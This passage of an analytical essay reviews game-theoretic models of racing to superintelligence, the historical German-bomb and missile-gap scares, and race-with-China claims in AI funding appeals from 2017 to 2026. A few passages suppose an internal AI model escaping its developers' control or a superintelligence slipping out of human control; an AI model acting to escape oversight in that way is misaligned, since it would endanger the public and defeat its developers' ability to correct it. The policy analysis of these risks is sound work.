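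Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR, which tests frontier AI models, inside the companies to track unreleased models. Their calculation may understate the value of doing so because it includes no harm from a hidden model before its release. An internal model that escaped its developers' control could cause a disaster before any rival knew it existed.

### States that would rather pause

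*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds three similar ranges in a simpler game between two states. Each state decides once whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for both states. A state that wins after racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does.

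Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), and small differences in capability matter a good deal (the paper's uncertainty parameter is 0.1). If its rival pauses, a state can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing, but it takes on a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that racing against a paused rival stops being worthwhile when *C* reaches about 1.6. Between that value and about 8.9, each state will match its rival's choice to pause or race. Above 8.9, a state will pause even if its rival races.

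The first threshold is easy to meet if the catastrophe is human extinction, because a government only has to consider extinction 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the threshold drops to about 0.8.

In an unequal race, the leader can pause while the laggard keeps racing. With a lead of 0.2, slightly more than a state can gain by racing, the leader prefers to pause once *C* passes about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard will not join the pause until *C* reaches about 3.6.

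A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe, so Roussel and colleagues are assuming that taking more time solves the whole safety problem. They also assume the 15 percent figure, which they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. They argue that governments are coming to see the cost of losing control as higher, and cite open letters, polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but not what value any government would assign to *C*. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe.

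*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centers or chip plants before the project was finished. The technology would also have to improve extremely fast to outrun every rival, and its developers would be most likely to lose control of it while it was improving that fast. And whoever controlled a weapon that could defeat every foreign military could probably overthrow the American government too.

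They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine, so an agreement could work even if inspections missed many violations.

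The low threshold comes from the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help. In another of their examples, even a cautious government might race. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It races because the first risk is smaller. If an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, the same government would stop.

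Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify such an agreement, since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They concede that verification would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal military secrets, though they expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

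In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This gives the laggard a positive reason to comply, and such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing.

### When fear of coming second wins

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in 2025, is the most pessimistic of these models. Its subtitle refers to a "suicide region", in which developers deploy an AI even though each expects to lose by it. Let *V* be the value of a safe AI to the winner, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the cost of a disaster to each side. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

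Going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Going second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term cancels out, so going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. With *I* = 1, *π* = 0.5 and *D* = 10, this means *V* must exceed 2. But deploying does not break even until *V* reaches 12, so between 2 and 12 a developer would rather deploy at a loss than let its rival deploy. A worse disaster widens this range. If *D* doubles to 20, the upper end rises to 22 while the lower end stays at 2.

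The two lines leave out the possibility that neither developer deploys. If *V* = 5 in the same example, going first is worth −3.5, going second is worth −5, and each developer gets 0 if both wait. A developer that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. Deploying is better only if it thinks there is more than a 70 percent chance that the rival will deploy. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will accelerate by default. The conclusion follows from that assumption, but the other models treat what the rival will do as the open question.

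Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. In one example, a developer that thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and its rival's only 45 percent, will deploy once *V* passes 1 instead of 2. This small difference in confidence matters more when the possible disaster is larger. A serious accident could therefore make such a developer hurry.

Tan's main remedies change the payoffs. One requires a developer to put up money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To restore the best outcome for both sides, the sum would have to be twice *D*, which nobody could pay if *D* were the loss from global ruin. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 45 percent of it would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Verification helps when it shows that the rival is far from finished, but if it shows that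 the rival is close to finishing, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system.

### What waiting buys

Slowing down makes sense only if the extra time reduces the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that learn to make a technology safer over time, which gives them a reason to wait.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in their model that safety improvements can lead states to take more risks, which partly or wholly offsets the benefit. Suppose the most powerful version of a technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, so neither state will use it. Researchers then reduce the chance to 10 percent, and both states decide the risk is acceptable. The chance of a disaster from the technology has risen from zero to at least 10 percent, even though the technology is safer. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is drivers who speed up because they are wearing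 seat belts.

Gan finds a milder version of the same effect. If a rule makes the three racing companies raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the companies also raise the share they use to make AI more capable from 50 to 75 percent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit each company's pace.

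Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result about safety research. If safety advances faster, companies that pace along the line can also advance faster, so they give up less by pacing. In the earlier example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.10 becomes high enough to eliminate the racing equilibrium. This result depends on the hazard jumping to its full level as soon as companies cross the line. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance past the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

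Delay can also do harm. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds. If research did not reduce the hazard, each extra month would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a rule designed for the companies' joint benefit would not slow them down.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan divides the incentive to race into parts by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) before a company will accept it. Under a common rule that binds all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, since the only drawback of delay is that the reward comes later. A company deciding alone counts only its own third of the danger it creates, which adds 0.50 percentage points to the reduction it demands. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points,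 bringing the total to about 8.3 percent, 33 times what the common rule requires.

In Gan's model, a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest, so that arriving early no longer helps a company win, achieves 63 of those points, or 91 percent. But the contest and companies' failure to count all the danger they create reinforce each other, so the contest's share depends on which Gan removes first. If companies first have to count all the danger, the contest explains 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

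The size of the contest's part also depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them do so, and the 7.5 percent is what remained after the other two causes. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to 25 percent, the contest's average share fell to 44 percent, so which cause matters more depends on how dangerous one thinks the race is.

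In the model, if one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if all three followed it.

### What anyone can measure

The models differ most in how large they assume the danger is, and estimates of it also vary widely. Gan cites figures ranging from medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers to 75 percent for a takeoff at full speed. Spread evenly over 18 months, a 5 percent chance of disaster is a hazard of about 0.03 a year, 10 percent is 0.07, and 75 percent is 0.92. With the cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.15 used above, one of these hazards falls in each of Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges. The comparison is rough, because the estimates cover different outcomes and periods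 and the cutoffs come from invented profit figures. Still, it shows that someone who accepts the whole model can find support in it for either racing or pacing. There have been no past disasters of this kind to count, and Tan acknowledges that both the cost of ruin and the probability of a safe AI are unobservable.

The speed of safety progress is no easier to measure. Fudenberg and Koh put safety and capability on the same scale, so that one can be ahead of the other. Developers have many tests of what a model can do, but no agreed test of how much capability current safety methods can handle.

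Researchers could gather evidence on the prize in ordinary commercial competition. Sales figures could show how much a company gains from its own improvements (*α*) and loses from its rivals' (*β*). Gan's main case implies that a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, and data on how often customers switch could test whether such a lead is worth that much today. Neither kind of data could show what a lead would be worth when the prize is being the first to own a superintelligence, as it is in the models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues.

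A rival's actions will depend partly on its intentions, but some of the relevant facts can be observed now. Satellites can detect large data centers, and evaluators working inside a company can see how far its internal AI models are ahead of its released ones. That lag is the only quantity in these models of rivalry that a company could both measure and choose to shorten.

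## The German atomic bomb and the missile gap

Twice in the twentieth century, Americans hurried to build a weapon because they believed a rival was ahead, and later learned that the rival had far less than they expected. In the Second World War they feared a German atomic bomb, and from 1957 to 1961 they feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

### The race with Germany

Scientists in Germany split uranium in 1938, and physicists who had left Europe, such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, worried that their former colleagues would use the discovery to make a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, many believed that Germany was as much as two years ahead. Without evidence to the contrary, they assumed that its best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry.

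Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German program and was assuming that the Germans were as capable as the Americans. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also self-serving, since it helped Compton argue for speeding up his project.

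That same month, Germany decided against a crash program. Belfield and Ruhl (2022) explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* that Albert Speer, the armaments chief, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. It kept a small research program on nuclear reactors and never built the huge plants a bomb required. Compton was right that the Germans understood the physics, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build than the Americans did, and they doubted that anyone else would build one during the war.

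### How the Allies found out

By the end of 1943, the British had largely worked out that Germany was unlikely to build an atomic bomb. They had a spy in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. They could easily keep track of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of work on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely, but could not treat "indirect and negative evidence" as final. Wellerstein finds this caution understandable, because failing to see a bomb project did not prove there was none. He adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, who could use even a remote chance of a German bomb to justify nearly anything.

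Officials stopped saying the United States was in a race before they were certain that it wasn't. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy." In June he told some of them that it *had been* in a serious race.

The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the invading armies and seized German laboratories, papers and researchers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, on the documents that convinced him Germany had no atomic weapons. The team found these documents at Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the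 remaining German scientists and materials.

### Why the work went on

By then the project had another purpose. As early as June 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, had discussed with President Roosevelt how the project's emphasis would shift if the target were Japan. The German threat had helped start the project, but its leaders no longer needed that threat as a reason to continue.

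Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist Wellerstein identifies who left the Los Alamos bomb laboratory when the German threat disappeared. Rotblat had begun to doubt the threat earlier but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, according to an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. In his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that once it was clear that Germany had given up, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, although four decades later he could not vouch for the exact words.

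When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that parts of the file were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, so his colleagues could not tell from his departure that he had quit on principle.

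Rotblat learned why other scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project from conversations before and after he left. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

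Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. With better intelligence, they argue, the United States might have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons and spent the project's money, 0.4 percent of the country's output in 1944, on other weapons. The Soviet Union, which stole American designs, would also have needed longer to build a bomb. But the intelligence would have had to reach Washington in 1942, and Germany could still have decided later to pursue a bomb.

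### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. The CIA's analysts accepted his claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an agency history that remained secret until 2011.

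The CIA, the State Department and the military services prepared joint forecasts of Soviet missile strength and recorded their disagreements in footnotes. The table shows how many ICBM launchers they expected. The forecasts come from the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, CIA briefing notes from May 1961, and the June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*. The actual numbers are from Parkinson and Potter. The CIA column shows the director's view from the 1960 estimate and the main text of the 1961 joint estimate.

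| | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For mid-1961, forecast in 1960** | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| **For mid-1961, estimated that June** | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
| **For mid-1963, forecast in 1960** | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| **For mid-1963, forecast in June 1961** | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |

The Air Force always gave the highest figure for the Soviet force. It operated America's ICBMs and long-range bombers, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for money. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the defense budget, gave the lowest figures. Parkinson and Potter remark that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

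Self-interest does not explain every overestimate in the table. Neither the CIA nor the State Department had a missile force to pay for. Yet the CIA's 1960 forecast for the following summer was more than 37 times the real number, and in June 1961 the State Department's intelligence office put the Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers, above the CIA's range. Even the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 was more than 12 times the real number.

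People with a stake in American missiles sometimes lowered their estimates, too. In August 1959 the CIA consulted a panel that included a Hughes Aircraft executive and the admiral in charge of the Navy's Polaris missile program. Its earlier members had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July, but there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program, which analysts had believed was a crash effort, was moving at a "deliberate" pace. It still thought the Soviets could have as many as 400 or 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

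### Why the forecasts were so wrong

The analysts' main mistake was to infer, reasonably, that the Soviets would widely deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, because they kept testing it. But the SS-6 was huge, needed a lot of support equipment and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

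American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot one down on its way to suspected missile sites, and the flights over the country ended.

This left analysts arguing about what their failure to find missile bases meant. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a force of about 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such an effort. The Air Force had its own list of suspected sites but handed it over only after an interagency committee, led by an Air Force colonel, asked for the evidence. A working group then examined about 95 locations and could confirm only the known test range.

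In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief argued that this lack of evidence was important, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". His Air Force counterpart reasoned instead from his belief that the Soviets wanted military superiority over the United States, and his service held that the search was missing the missiles. Finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found something. Groves had faced the same problem in 1944, and in June 1961 the analysts admitted that they could not tell whether their coverage was poor or there was little to find.

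### The gap in politics

In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson chaired a hearing on why forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had fallen. The previous defense secretary had testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor said there was no gap and explained that analysts had switched from estimating what the Soviets could build to estimating what they intended to build. Senators were skeptical, and their lawyer questioned the CIA director, Allen Dulles, until early evening. Air Force generals were publicly warning that the Soviets could destroy America's ability to retaliate, and Johnson, John F. Kennedy and other influential senators often supported them.

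Kennedy won the Democratic nomination that summer, with Johnson as his running mate. He campaigned on the missile gap, arguing that the Republican administration had let the country fall behind. The issue helped him, but he may have believed the claim, since Dulles himself was forecasting 150 Soviet missiles by the following summer.

### What the satellites found

An American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and another photographed an ICBM site that December. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge missile program. Clearer satellite pictures in June and July showed two missile complexes.

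The September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, lowered the figure for Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the actual number. The Air Force dissented again, claiming that the Soviets already had about 50 and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who had believed in the gap, wrote in a memoir quoted by Belfield and Ruhl that the 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. Four matches the later count, not the range in the September estimate, but the United States was ahead by either figure. The Soviets did have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, and analysts had estimated that number about right.

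The American buildup continued after the news. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted some 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, according to Gresham, a writer on military history. The United States eventually deployed 1,000, about 11 times the whole Soviet ICBM force of mid-1963. The supposed gap cannot account for all of them, because Washington also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack.

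In the following years American analysts made the opposite mistake. The CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that when analysts made forecasts in the 1960s, they failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers.

### A secret program that was real

American intelligence has also missed real programs. Houghton, in a dissertation on wartime and postwar scientific intelligence, notes that the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb almost four years earlier than American experts expected. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden for much longer.

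President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. At the end of 1971, months before signing a treaty that banned such weapons, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 facilities, some belonging to a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The Soviets could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to do so. Western governments got detailed evidence from the head of a major laboratory who defected in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began. Mikhail Gorbachev still repeatedly denied that the program existed, but Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

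The Soviets assumed that the United States had secretly continued its program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007). The FBI and the Army had encouraged this belief. They were feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to report that the American program was still running. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

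Historians have disagreed about the deception's effect. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in a book that year that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Internal documents from 1986 to 1992 don't mention the deception, but they were written too long after that decision to show whether it played a part. The two judgments could both be right if the false reports led the Soviets to make more anthrax but not to break the treaty.

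The Soviets also had motives unrelated to American weapons. They started their program in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. Zilinskas writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind in their field, "play[ed] the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. Their professional interest helped create a weapons program that outsiders had good reason to fear.

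### The warning about AI

Belfield and Ruhl do not claim that every race is imaginary. They advise governments to collect better intelligence and listen to dissenters, which Washington failed to do when the Army and Navy doubted the missile gap. They consider AI especially prone to false alarms because software is harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy something that may be impossible. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had a similar effect, although the missiles were possible to build.

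In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl thought that American warnings of an "AI gap" with China were exaggerated, because the United States and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent. This was evidence of each side's capabilities, but it could not show what China intended. Germany, for example, understood in 1942 how an atomic bomb might work but decided not to build one.

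## Race claims in appeals for money, 2017 to 2026

During the missile gap, the Air Force gave the highest counts of Soviet missiles and stood to gain the most from a bigger budget. Since 2017, people who build or invest in AI have made claims about a race with China while asking the US government or private investors for money. The government gave much less for AI research than they wanted, while private spending grew enormously.

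### A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up with it. The story comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discuss the article with a Lawfare editor in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

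American intelligence agencies found no evidence that China had a crash program to build AGI, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch," Transformer reports. China's 2017 national AI plan covered a whole industry and was far from such a program.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so Altman was seeking money for his organization, not for shareholders. There is no sign that the government provided the money. OpenAI raised its billions from the private sector, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

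The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI executives had liked an idea known inside the company as the "countries plan", which PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* describes as a scheme to pit world leaders against each other. The executives dropped it after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI replied that it had been considering ways to encourage cooperation between nations, but the New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time that support its reporting.

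In January 2025, Altman made a different kind of appeal, for President-elect Trump's backing, which could help him raise money elsewhere. In a 25-minute phone call, he told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's term, according to The Japan Times (2025). Altman was preparing to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion of private money on data centers.

### The Schmidt commission

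The most detailed request for public money came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member panel that Congress had set up to advise it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Work was its vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, part of the commission's final report of March 2021, they warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and said the country had to win the competition with China. They called $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending in the following years.

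The commission wanted Congress to double spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the research chapter of NSCAI's report, put that spending at just under $1 billion in 2020. The table compares the yearly targets in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* with federal totals from NITRD, the program that coordinates the government's computing research.

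| Fiscal year | Commission's target for non-defense AI research | Federal AI research, including some defense research |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | $4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| **2024** | $8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| **2025** | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (requested) |

The comparison overstates the commission's success, because the right-hand column includes money for DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and other military research, as a breakdown by Federal Budget IQ shows. Even with that money included, the government spent less than two-fifths of the target in 2024, and slightly less than it had spent the year before.

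The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics' science-policy newsletter. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but was still less than a quarter of that goal.

The appeal for money for chip manufacturing was more successful. Schmidt and Work had suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive it, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the chip industry. However, Congress had already authorized chip subsidies in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. The commission's earlier recommendations may have contributed, but a worldwide chip shortage was also closing car factories at the time. Schmidt and Work mentioned that the shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5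 billion.

Schmidt claimed more influence than these figures suggest. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) quotes him as saying that the commission helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". Such a figure can include spending that Congress has authorized but not yet funded. The letter also mentions $75 million that a Senate defense bill set aside to carry out the commission's recommendations.

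### What Schmidt stood to gain

Warren's letter draws on reporting by CNBC and Protocol, a technology news site. Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. While he chaired the commission, his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invested in companies that won federal contracts. One company it backed, Duality Technologies, won work from DARPA in that period. Another, Rebellion Defense, was eligible for up to $950 million in Air Force contracts. Schmidt also personally invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed that investment to the government, but the public learned only later of its connection to his official work.

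Warren called this a clear conflict of interest. It gave Schmidt a reason to favor higher spending, but it doesn't show that he shaped any recommendation to help a company he owned. Some of the commission's proposals also went against the interests of the largest AI companies. The commission complained that a few companies dominated the field, and it wanted public computing resources for universities and smaller developers. Schmidt's own interests were mixed, since he had made his fortune at Google but was now investing in start-ups.

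Schmidt also had money in China. In 2019 one of his foundations put nearly $17 million into a fund linked to Hillhouse Capital, a large investor in Chinese technology, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*. That November, two weeks after his commission warned Congress about China, he flew to Beijing and met investors in Chinese AI. He told a former Chinese deputy foreign minister that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, according to her institute.

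A Hillhouse spokesperson told Quartz that the portfolio had never had "any exposure to any pure AI companies". The Tech Transparency Project lists Alibaba and Baidu among the portfolio's holdings, which is consistent with that statement because both companies develop AI alongside other businesses. Bloomberg had reported that another Schmidt foundation held shares in Alibaba and Tencent. Schmidt's spokesperson said an outside manager had chosen them without his involvement.

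Schmidt's Chinese investments are weaker evidence of a motive than his American ones, because they would not have gained from an American spending drive against China and might have lost value. At most, they show that he did not see the rivalry as a reason to stay out of Chinese technology.

When the commission closed, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which continued to warn about China. The privacy group EPIC notes that the commission boasted on Twitter of its almost immediate effect on legislation.

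### Companies that sell to the Pentagon

Palantir sells data and AI software to armed forces, and Scale AI became known for preparing training data for AI models. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has argued that "either we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang, then Scale's head, told a House Armed Services subcommittee in July 2023 that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If Wang meant all spending, private investment is evidence against his claim, since Chinese AI companies have invested only a fraction of what American ones have. Both companies wanted a larger Pentagon AI budget, but Transformer gives no specific sum that either requested.

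Scale received a Defense Department deal worth up to $249 million, and Palantir an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion. Transformer places both deals in the same period as the warnings, but Scale's dates from January 2022, a year and a half before Wang's testimony, so it cannot have resulted from that testimony. Palantir's agreement, from August 2025, combined 75 existing contracts, and the $10 billion is a ceiling on what the Army may spend over ten years.

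An officer who had used the software and liked it would have a reason to buy more, even without believing there is an arms race. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that can find targets on their own, has given armies another reason to buy AI.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a different body that advises Congress, asked for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how such a project could work, says that Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. The commission did not name a sum. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Karp, whose company would have been an obvious candidate for government AI work.

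Two commissioners were still promoting the idea to Axios (2025) the following February. But Congress had not created the program by November 2025, when the commission's next report called for a new initiative in quantum technology and tighter rules on selling chips to China, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

Two commissions cited China in very large requests for research money, and Congress left most of the money out of the budget. That record doesn't support what Samm Sacks of New America described to Transformer as an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

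### "Situational Awareness"

Private investors were more receptive. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that circulated widely in Silicon Valley, in Washington and on Wall Street. He began by estimating that developers were increasing the computing power behind their best models about threefold a year and that better algorithms were making that power about three times as effective each year, for a combined improvement of roughly tenfold a year. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size could produce AI able to do the work of AI researchers by around 2027.

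Companies could then run huge numbers of these artificial researchers, which might make a decade of progress in algorithms within a year. The result would be superintelligence, which could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize this and try to catch up, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake." He therefore called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity, and for much stronger security at American laboratories.

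Each step depends on the one before, and the later ones are harder to check. Trends in computing power are measurable, but nobody has measured how fast a laboratory of artificial researchers would improve itself, or how China would respond. But an investor didn't need to accept the whole argument, because if companies spent heavily on data centers, the owners of chips and power plants would profit whether or not superintelligence arrived and whichever country built it.

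Aschenbrenner made that investment through a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which he founded in September 2024. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The minimum investment was $25 million, and investors could not withdraw for two years, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the fund bought shares in power companies and Bitcoin miners. Bitcoin miners were attractive because they already had sites with large electricity connections.

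The fund returned 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, against about 6 percent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In October 2025 it had more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman's *As AI bubble warnings mount* (2025). It later passed $20 billion and had gained more than 1,000 percent since its launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*.

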